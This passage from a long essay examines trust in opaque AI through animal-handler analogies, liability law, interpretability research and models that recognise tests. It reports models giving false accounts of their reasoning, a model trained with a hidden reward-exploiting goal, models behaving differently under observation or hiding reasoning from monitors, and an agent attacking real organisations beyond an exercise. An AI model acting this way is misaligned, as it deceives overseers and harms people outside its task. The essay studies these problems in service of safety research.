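The questionnaire based on this work, Ullman and Malle's *MDMT* (2019), asks people to rate an agent from 0 to 7 on four words for each dimension. They can also answer "Does Not Fit", and often do when asked whether a simple robot has integrity. The reliable and capable dimensions make up what Wood calls performance trust, which is close to what philosophers call reliance. The sincere and ethical dimensions make up moral trust.

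The evidence for four separate dimensions is weaker than for these two broad kinds. Malle and Ullman report that people's ratings on the different dimensions tend to rise and fall together. In their experiment with 798 participants, *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), two dimensions also fit the data better than four. They have since added a fifth dimension, benevolence, and renamed sincerity "transparency", by which they mean honesty rather than a visible mechanism.

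Wood's main example compares two targeting systems. One hits enemy vehicles every time but ignores nearby civilians. The other holds fire when civilians may be present, so it destroys fewer vehicles but behaves better. Wood thinks it is a mistake to ask which system is more trustworthy overall. Trust also depends on the mission, since peacekeepers might distrust a highly lethal drone that an army fighting another army would value.

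### Trust without transparency

Wood argues that trust has never required transparency, since people trust one another in all four ways without seeing into each other's minds. An opaque weapon could also earn at least three of the four kinds through its behaviour. It is capable if it works in tests, and reliable if it keeps working under many different conditions. If it always holds back when a target is unclear, people might call it ethical, though Wood admits the word is awkward for a machine. He doubts that an AI system could have the fourth quality, sincerity.

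He is also cautious about systems that explain their own decisions. An explanation helps only if the user trusts it, and he suggests that users may lose more trust in a system whose explanations turn out to be wrong than in one that never gave explanations.

All this makes a good case that people can trust something they do not understand, but it does not show that they should. Patients trusted Zholia Alemi, for example, who worked as a psychiatrist without being qualified. The tests Wood describes record past performance, so they provide little evidence about very rare failures or conditions that nobody tried. Other people are opaque too, but a soldier can question a comrade and knows from experience how fear and tiredness affect human judgement.

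### What familiarity can teach

According to Wood, trust depends more on familiarity than on technical knowledge. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about the causes of animal behavior. Pilots and tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what. Wood wants AI handlers to develop the same sense for their systems, partly because nobody has time to read explanations during a battle.

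Pet ownership shows that familiarity increases trust, but not that it makes predictions more accurate. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour well, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. After four years with Clever Hans, von Osten was still wrong about how the horse got his answers. Pfungst worked it out by experiment within weeks. Drug-dog handlers also know their animals well, but Lit's study suggests that the handlers' expectations can affect where the dogs alert.

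Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition imply that a handler's feel for a machine is worth having only where failures have warning signs and the handler quickly learns whether a hunch was right. A tank commander who hears an odd noise from the engine usually has both. A radiologist working with a screening program has much less to learn from, because a missed cancer may take two years to appear. The operator of a targeting system may never find out who was in the building it hit. Wood's approach therefore suits work in which mistakes soon become obvious, which excludes some of the medical and military work he has in mind.

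### A handler's job

Wood wants handlers to be present while developers train the system, so that the handlers see what data it learns from and what mistakes it makes. Handlers should also try to trick it into failing. In the field, an officer may order a handler to use the system, but the handler must judge whether using it would be lawful and call off a strike that would endanger too many civilians. Afterwards, handlers should help technicians find out what went wrong and have some say in how the technicians retrain the system.

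Trying to make the system fail is probably the most useful of these tasks, because it does not depend on intuition. Pfungst did something similar with his blinders and false cues. Attending the training is less practical for a hospital that buys a finished product, and no single person could follow everything a large model learns from. Wood thinks buying a trained AI system is like buying a trained dog, which won't reliably obey a stranger.

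Guide dogs suggest a compromise, in which owners get to know their dogs but have to take the school's selection and training on trust. Instructors do most of the training, usually wearing blindfolds to give the dog a sense of what guiding a blind person is like, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The school then matches each dog with an owner, and the two train together. Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead* reports that most puppies bred by the schools never qualify.

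In Wood's account the handler restrains the machine, but guide dogs also restrain their handlers. The Seeing Eye, for example, trains its dogs to refuse a command to step off an empty subway platform. This skill is difficult because a dog must obey ordinary commands at once and still refuse dangerous ones. Trainers at the Israel Guide Dog Center spend months on it, according to the center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025).

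A guide dog can stop or go round an obstacle, but The Seeing Eye's *Access & Advocacy* explains that the blind person decides where to go and how to get there. Designers could similarly let an AI system refuse a dangerous instruction but not choose a different goal. If a dog refuses by mistake, its owner usually loses a little time. This arrangement would work well for a program that pays invoices, but less well for one that runs a ventilator, because stopping could kill the patient.

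### Tight and loose reins

In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) at NASA's Langley Research Center proposed the horse as a model for automated cars and aircraft. They were worried about pilots who had become supervisors of automatic systems they could not always follow. These pilots often asked "What is it doing now?" and were badly prepared to take over when something went wrong.

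The NASA paper compares a cyclist and a mounted policeman in a crowded park. The cyclist has to stop to read a map, whereas the policeman can look away because his horse avoids trees and people by itself. He still feels what the horse is doing through the saddle and reins. A rider directs the horse closely on a tight rein and lets it choose its own path on a loose one. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that these may be two ends of a continuous scale.

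A vehicle might replace reins with a control stick that pushes back against the driver's hand. The driver could let the vehicle steer around obstacles, then take over by gripping the stick more firmly. If the vehicle could not determine where to go, it would slow down and get the driver involved again. If the driver collapsed, the vehicle would move to a safe state.

This is a design proposal, not evidence that such vehicles are safer, and the paper warns that horses need watching even on routine rides. But it adds to Wood's account that a rider on a loose rein still receives a constant stream of information. Much of a rider's feel for a horse comes from signs such as its ears, which turn back when it is angry. When it is afraid, its ears point forward and its body is tense. An AI system gives no such signs unless its designers build them in and check that they are accurate. An office worker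 who gives a software agent access to thousands of files is like a rider loosening the reins, but may get no warning when the agent starts deleting the wrong files.

### Why Darling prefers animals to people

Kate Darling, who studies people's relationships with robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the usual comparison of robots with humans has distorted the debate about them. In *The New Breed*, Darling (2022) argues that the comparison makes people assume robots will inevitably take over human jobs and friendships, and so overlook their choices about how to design and use robots. Animals also sense, learn and make decisions, but people have mostly used them to do things people could not do alone, such as ploughing with oxen and sending messages by pigeon. In Kozlov's interview with her, *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, Darling gives the modern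 example of underwater robots that help scientists study climate change.

Darling acknowledges that robots and animals differ. Animals can feel, while robots, she writes, "suffer no differently than a kitchen blender". She also thinks animals cope with unexpected situations more easily than any machine.

Her comparison is useful for thinking about what to build, and a robot doesn't have to behave like an ox for that. It is less reassuring about jobs than it was when the book first came out in 2021, because a language model can do the farmer's accounts and write his letters, which an ox could not. It is also a weaker guide to how an AI system will behave, which a handler needs to know.

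### How AI models differ from dogs

Wood himself lists several differences between animals and AI systems. Animals make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas an AI system may fail because of a programming error, bad training data or deliberate interference by an enemy. A dog's mistake often has to do with one situation, but an AI system's mistake may reveal a fault that affects every machine running the same program. Having identical copies also helps, because developers can run one version through the same situation thousands of times and warn all its handlers about what they find, which is impossible with a dog.

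Wood also worries that soldiers will become too attached to their machines. He cites a tearful bomb-disposal soldier who brought in a damaged robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests pairing handlers with a program that can move between machines, so that the handlers can accept losing a machine. But he also wants them to regard the system as a teammate, whether or not it is really an agent, and it may be hard to encourage that without encouraging attachment.

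A new dog handler can draw on what people already know about dogs in general. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, partly for their willingness to work with humans, and each generation is much like the last. Developers, however, may replace an AI model within months. Wood describes military machines as replaceable by functionally identical ones, which is true of another copy of the same program but not of a new version, because even a small fix can introduce a new fault, as it can in flight-control software.

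Some of a handler's skill should carry over to a new version of a system, just as a rider who changes horses still knows how to ride. Flemisch and colleagues hoped for a standard set of controls that would work in much the same way in cars and aircraft. But knowing how to give a command is different from knowing when the system will get it wrong. An employer could test this second skill by asking a handler to predict which tasks the new version will fail. Suppose it fails 20 tasks out of 100, and the handler names 20. Guessing would give 4 correct predictions on average. If the handler got 15 right with the old version and only 5 with the new one, very little of the ability to predict failures has carried over, even if the handler feels confident.

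A guide dog may learn to steal socks only when its owner is out. A language model can go further, because it can read its instructions and may be able to work out what its handler will check. Long experience of a model's behaviour under supervision could therefore give the handler a false picture of what it does at other times.

### Liability for animals

Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine's decision causes harm that no human foresaw, so that nobody seems responsible. Wood thinks his proposal helps to close this gap. The handler of an assault dog is responsible for its mistakes, because deciding when to take off the muzzle includes allowing for them, and Wood applies the same rule to AI.

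Darling said in an interview with Selinger (2021), *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, that blaming a runaway robot would be as absurd as blaming a tiger that escaped through a zookeeper's negligence. Laws on ancient clay tablets already dealt with oxen that wandered off and caused harm. But people put animals on trial in the fifteenth century, and InsideHook reports that in 2016 a European Parliament committee suggested a legal status that would make robots themselves liable, though the suggestion was not adopted.

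Under traditional common law, the owner of a dangerous wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, even if the owner was not careless. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* gives the example of a farmer whose pet wolf escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens. The farmer has to pay even if the wolf had always been tame. Under the traditional rule for domestic animals such as dogs, owners are strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that the particular animal was dangerous. Otherwise, they are liable only if they were careless. Many places now have stricter laws on dog bites.

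The rule for domestic animals would suit AI badly because it depends on an individual animal's record. Each new version of an AI system would start with a clean record, when people knew least about it. The rule for wild animals avoids this problem. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, defends strict liability for AI on similar grounds, pointing out that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do.

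Other legal scholars see less need for a comparison with animals. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI largely fits existing liability law. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) also favours strict liability, but compares an AI system to an employee, whose employer must pay for wrongs committed in the course of the job. Under all these approaches, a victim needs somebody to sue. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, compare abandoned robots to the Burmese pythons that unknown pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades. They discuss licensing and tagging high-risk machines so that officials can trace their owners.

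Strict liability determines who pays for an accident, but not whether that person deserves blame. Wood's handler may deserve blame for some harms that nobody could have predicted in detail. For example, if a soldier knows that a system is erratic in unfamiliar surroundings and releases it in a crowded town where it has never operated, the soldier is answerable for that choice even if the exact mistake comes as a surprise.

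A hidden flaw is different because a handler could work with the system for years without noticing it. Wood mentions one possible cause, an enemy tampering with the training data. Blaming the handler would also draw attention away from the developers who built the system and the commanders who chose it. Wood argues that handlers are responsible because they have taken part in the training and learned where the system fails. If an army gives them a finished product and a week's instruction, they have not had that chance.

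## Reading how a language model adds

A language model can add 36 and 59, although nobody wrote an addition rule into it. Its developers chose a training procedure and an architecture, which determines how the model combines its stored numbers with the text it receives. During training, the model predicts the next word of a huge amount of text, and the procedure adjusts billions of stored numbers to improve the predictions. Whatever method of addition the model has learned is somewhere in those numbers, but its developers can look at all of them and still not know what the method is.

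In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasted this with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer put that function in. AI systems, in a phrase Amodei borrowed from a colleague, are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but not the exact shape of the plant. Developers can therefore know everything about a model's architecture and training and still be in much the same position as the teacher of Turing's child machine. Anthropic's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says that the company does not understand how its models do most of the things they do.

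Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained model to try to find out how it produces its outputs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of the cases they examined was how the model adds 36 and 59.

### Finding features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and units called neurons process the information at each token. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.

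Researchers can record the activity of every neuron in a language model, but they rarely learn much from it. In models that recognise images, they have found neurons that respond to wheels or cars, but most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them.

Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons with a different set of units, called features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Training adjusts the second network to make this total as small as possible:

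reconstruction error + *λ* × activity penalty.

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the neurons' output and the imitation's output, summed over the layers. The penalty rises as more features become active, and *λ* sets how much it counts. Minimizing both trains the network to reproduce the neurons' output with few features active at a time. The version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name.

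To name a feature, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most strongly. For addition, they could do better by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting which ones activated the feature. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a grid.

The plots showed that several labels were wrong. The researchers had concluded from ordinary texts that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to one ending in 9, not to other pairs that give a 5, such as 7 and 8. Ameisen and colleagues point out that such mistakes must be much worse for features involved in refusing a request, since nobody can plot every possible request.

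### Two paths to 95

The researchers next drew a graph of how the active features affected one another on a particular prompt. If *s* is an earlier feature and *t* a later one, the arrow from *s* to *t* has the strength

*a* × *w*,

where *a* is the activity of *s* and *w* is the weight of the connection between them. The strengths of all the arrows into *t* add up to its total input, and *t* becomes active if that total is high enough.

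This simple addition works only because the researchers hold attention fixed as it was on that prompt. They also add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the imitation and the real model, but nobody can interpret these nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes that contribute little to the answer. It typically removes nine tenths of all the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explanation. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

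In the graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and this activates features for sums that end in 5. Together the two paths give the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

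### Changing features to test the graph

The graph describes the imitation, and the real model might work differently. To check, the researchers reversed the activity of a group of features in the real model and looked at what it answered.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path failed but the estimate stayed intact. The model answered 98 with high confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact digits. There is better evidence that the paths are separate, because suppressing the features for approximate size disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path.

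Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. Some of the changes they measured inside the model were bound to match the graph because of how they intervened, so those matches prove little.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a list of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes. It was also active where the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for sums and dates.

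### The model's explanation and its written reasoning

After the model answered 95, the researchers asked how it got there. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers drew the graph again for this longer conversation and found the same features as before, with no sign of the schoolbook method.

Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add because training favoured whatever internal numbers gave correct answers. Its explanation describes a good way to check the sum, but like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, the model gave a plausible reason that was not the real one.

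That explanation came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce the answer. Models also write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next, so written reasoning can help produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared cases in which the reasoning helped produce the answer with cases in which it did not.

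When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it worked out the square root of 64. It could not calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly. In one attempt, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no calculation, though the method could have missed one. In another attempt, the problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. According to the graph, it got this figure by dividing the user's answer by 5.

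The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning changed each time to arrive at the new suggestion. It still got 8 for the square root of 64, whatever the user suggested. Anyone can run this test on any model without looking inside it, and the test works for the same reason as Pfungst's false cues.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of the field, expects written reasoning to be most informative on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, because the model probably has to write down intermediate results to succeed at them. A two-digit sum is far too easy to require this. But the cosine example suggests a limit to this argument, since a model that cannot do a task at all may write down steps it doesn't use to reach its answer.

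### What the method misses

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those, the researchers think they found only a small part of what the model was doing.

Many of the failures involve attention. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model identified B as the correct option.

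Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. The researchers gave the model a garbled request to write software that steals passwords, and it refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because a feature that would normally prevent it has been switched off. For example, Haiku's features for being unable to answer a question are active by default and switch off when it recognises a name.

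An imitation can also produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper on the type of network that Anthropic used, tests this on a small artificial model whose mechanism the researchers already knew. The imitation replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which the penalty on active features favored. The paper has only preliminary evidence that this happens in real language models. Suppressing features changed the real model's answer to the addition problem, which partly protects the main result about addition from this concern. The experiments are weaker evidence about how many steps each path has.

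### Newer methods

Researchers have since worked on several of these problems. Anthropic published a way to include explanations of attention in the graphs in July 2025, according to its *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built their own versions of the method, including a software library for small models such as Gemma-2-2B.

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that produces ordinary sentences instead of graphs, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with an activation, the list of numbers at one point inside a model as it processes a text. One copy of the model turns the activation into a short description. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training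 rewards a close match, so the first copy learns to put as much of the relevant information as it can into words. After training, the rebuilt numbers accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

A description can produce a close match and still be false. In principle the two copies could develop a private code, so the researchers first train them on ordinary summaries and then penalise them for departing from these. The descriptions still sometimes mention phrases that are not in the text, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several neighbouring tokens and try to confirm them by other means.

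One such check used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit before Claude Opus 4.6 began the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, turned the edited text back into numbers and used the difference to alter the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

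Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test closer to a safety inspection. The company had trained a version of Haiku with a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI agent then had to identify the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new method, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools, so it still failed in most attempts. The method also takes too much computation to run on every token of a long conversation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

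Another Anthropic paper, from July 2026, may help explain why the model gave a wrong account of how it added. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude can report on and reason with only a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If the paths to 95 are part of that automatic processing, the model could have based its account only on explanations it had read.

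### What a finding supports

Knowing part of a mechanism lets researchers predict what a model will do in cases they have not tried. Once they knew that Haiku was working backwards from the user's suggestion, they could predict that a different suggestion would lead to different reasoning. They could not have predicted this from a record of correct cosines, especially if the users had always suggested the right answer.

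The addition study also shows how to check a model's explanations of itself. Without the graph, the explanation about carrying the 1 would have looked true, because it is coherent and leads to the right answer.

A finding can also help developers fix a model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. Descriptions from the new method suggested that misleading cues had led the model to take the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. Developers can correct examples like these. Ordinary testing would have shown how often the model switched languages, but not where to look for the cause.

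The graph for 36 + 59 covers one prompt and the plots cover two-digit sums, so they guarantee nothing about the whole model. They don't show how Haiku multiplies, let alone whether it would delete a customer's files. Engineers have a list of an airliner's parts and what each is for, but nobody has one for a language model. Amodei says that Anthropic found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of Sonnet's concepts.

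### How much assurance interpretability can provide

Amodei thinks this ignorance is unacceptable in systems that will be central to the economy and national security. In 2025 he expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027, and wanted interpretability to be ready in time. The long-term aim is something like an MRI scan for AI that would be highly likely to reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. He bet that the field would get there within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

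The main argument for looking inside a model is that deception is the fault its behaviour is least likely to reveal. Amodei compares behavioural tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Some early evidence that inspection could help came from an Anthropic exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them using interpretability tools.

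Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with a hidden goal of this kind. Its developers had trained it to exploit the known biases of the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to keep quiet about doing so. One feature representing those biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only 1 of 100 when they presented the same text without the conversation format. The model often added a verse to its poems about the poem itself, and suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent. So a hidden goal can leave traces that researchers can find and alter, although these researchers had the advantage over an inspector of a new model of already knowing what the goal was.

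Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argued against that view in 2025. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests are weak evidence that a system is not deceptive, but thinks critics of those tests have not held interpretability to the same standard. Researchers have no independent record of what a model is computing, so they cannot measure how much they have missed. Finding a deceptive mechanism would be informative, but failing to find one might only mean that it was in a part of the model nobody understood. Nanda asks whether understanding 90, 99 or even 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools could not read them. In an interview with Nanda, Wiblin reports the conclusion that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

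An inspection that finds nothing wrong may provide little reassurance. Suppose 1 model in 10 has a dangerous hidden goal, and an inspection finds such a goal half the time and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the goal and 50 of those pass, along with the 900 safe ones. A model that passes still has a 50 in 950 chance of being dangerous, or about 5 per cent. To reduce this to about 0.1 per cent, the inspection would have to find 99 per cent of the hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues, who work for Amodei's company, write that there is a very significant likelihood that their own method would miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing should change anyone's opinion only modestly.

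The results published by mid-2026 favour Nanda's view on reliability. An auditor that identifies a planted motive in 15 per cent of attempts is far from detecting most problems, although that was one artificial and deliberately difficult test. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years could still prove right, and Nanda says large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research could change the outlook in ways that are hard to predict.

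Their practical advice differs less than their forecasts do. Nanda also wants more investment in interpretability, as one layer of protection among several. Even an inspection that misses half of all hidden goals is worth having if it catches some of the models that passed every other test, but it adds much less if it fails on the same models as the other tests. Nanda suggests combining inspection with cheap automatic monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning, and staged opportunities to misbehave. The staged opportunities work only if the model does not realise they are staged.

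## AI agents that recognise tests

Suppose a company tests an AI agent on fake invoices before letting it pay real ones, and the agent handles a thousand correctly. This is evidence about how it will handle real invoices only if it would treat them the same way, and an agent that can tell the difference might not. It could tell from an inbox that holds five emails instead of thousands, or from supplier names that all sound made up.

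Evaluation awareness is an AI model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Language models' training data includes much text about how people test AI models, which may help them recognise a test.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. The software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and the time since the engine started to detect a test. It ran the emissions controls fully during tests and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

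The laboratory measurements were accurate, but repeating them would only have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year and admitted what its software did only after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation. Other researchers later extracted the program from the engine computers and found the code that compared the car's driving with the test schedule.

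AI agents are harder to expose in either of these ways. A gas analyser works as well on a motorway as in a laboratory, but no instrument measures whether an agent is behaving honestly. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector on purpose, so there was code to find. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and the cause would be somewhere among the model's billions of parameters.

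### What a recognised test is worth

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is faulty. A faulty model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the cases it takes for real, but never when it recognises a test. A sound model never misbehaves. After a series of tests with no misbehaviour, the odds that the model is faulty are

odds before × *P*(clean results if faulty) / *P*(clean results if sound).

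Before testing, the odds that the model is faulty are 1 to 99. If it recognises all of a thousand tests, it is certain to pass them whether it is faulty or sound. The probability of passing is the same in both cases, so their ratio is 1 and the chance that the model is faulty is still 1 per cent.

Now suppose the model fails to recognise 40 of the thousand tests. The probability that a faulty model would behave well in all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. Multiplying the odds of 1/99 by this gives about 0.00015, so the chance that the model is faulty falls to about 0.015 per cent. The whole improvement comes from the 40 unrecognised tests.

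The 40 tests are much weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour. If a faulty model misbehaves in only 1 in 1,000 of the cases it thinks are real, 40 clean results lower the chance of a fault from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent. Even a thousand unrecognised tests would lower it only to about 0.37 per cent. A short run of failure-free flying is weak evidence about rare failures for the same reason.

The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised tests are as tempting as the recognised ones. That may be wrong, because a model will probably most easily recognise dramatic tests, such as one that offers it a chance to steal. The tests it mistakes for real work may involve only routine invoices, on which even a faulty model would behave well.

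### How often models notice

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before companies release them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post published in December 2026, reports some of the results. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 per cent of runs. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives this figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Fable 5.2, the version available to the public, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

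A model can consider whether it is being tested without believing that it is, so the 96 per cent should not be equated with the 960 recognised tests in the example. Someone who wonders during every phone call whether the caller is a fraudster has not recognised any fraud. It would also help to know how often the model wonders about this while working for real customers. If it does so just as often, the thought does not distinguish tests from real use, and a model that acted on it would act the same way in both.

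Anthropic reports its own measure in the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. An investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs inside the model that it is treating the situation as a test, and an AI judge scores each transcript, the record of one run, from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs seem connected to something the model chose to do. cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

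Looking inside the model matters here because models do not always mention that they suspect a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Mythos Preview, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. This figure and the 43 per cent do not form a trend, because the 43 per cent counts only cases where the thought was linked to a choice.

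### Whether noticing changes what they do

If a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, its test results are just as useful even if it recognises every test. Cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. Anthropic aims for it too. In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested or observed.

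The 43 per cent figure is some evidence against invariance, because it counts only transcripts in which awareness appeared to shape a choice. But cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model could earn a high score by refusing a harmful request because it suspects a test, or by carrying it out because it thinks nobody real will suffer.

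A more direct method is to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, the model behaved slightly worse. With Opus 4.7, a similar intervention increased deception by more than it had in earlier models. These experiments are the best evidence that awareness improves some models' behaviour in tests, although suppressing one representation may disturb others. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI told agents a monitor was watching them, they wrote noticeably less of their reasoning, which makes them harder to check even if their actions don't change.

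An agent can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In a July 2026 exercise, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network and deliberately left the model's internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

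AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That belief cannot fully explain the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

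Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They are right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do the same harm as one that knows they are real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the evaluation. More good results from the same kind of test would not settle the disagreement, since either explanation would lead us to expect them.

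### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what users want, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that has learned either one will behave the same way and get the same scores.

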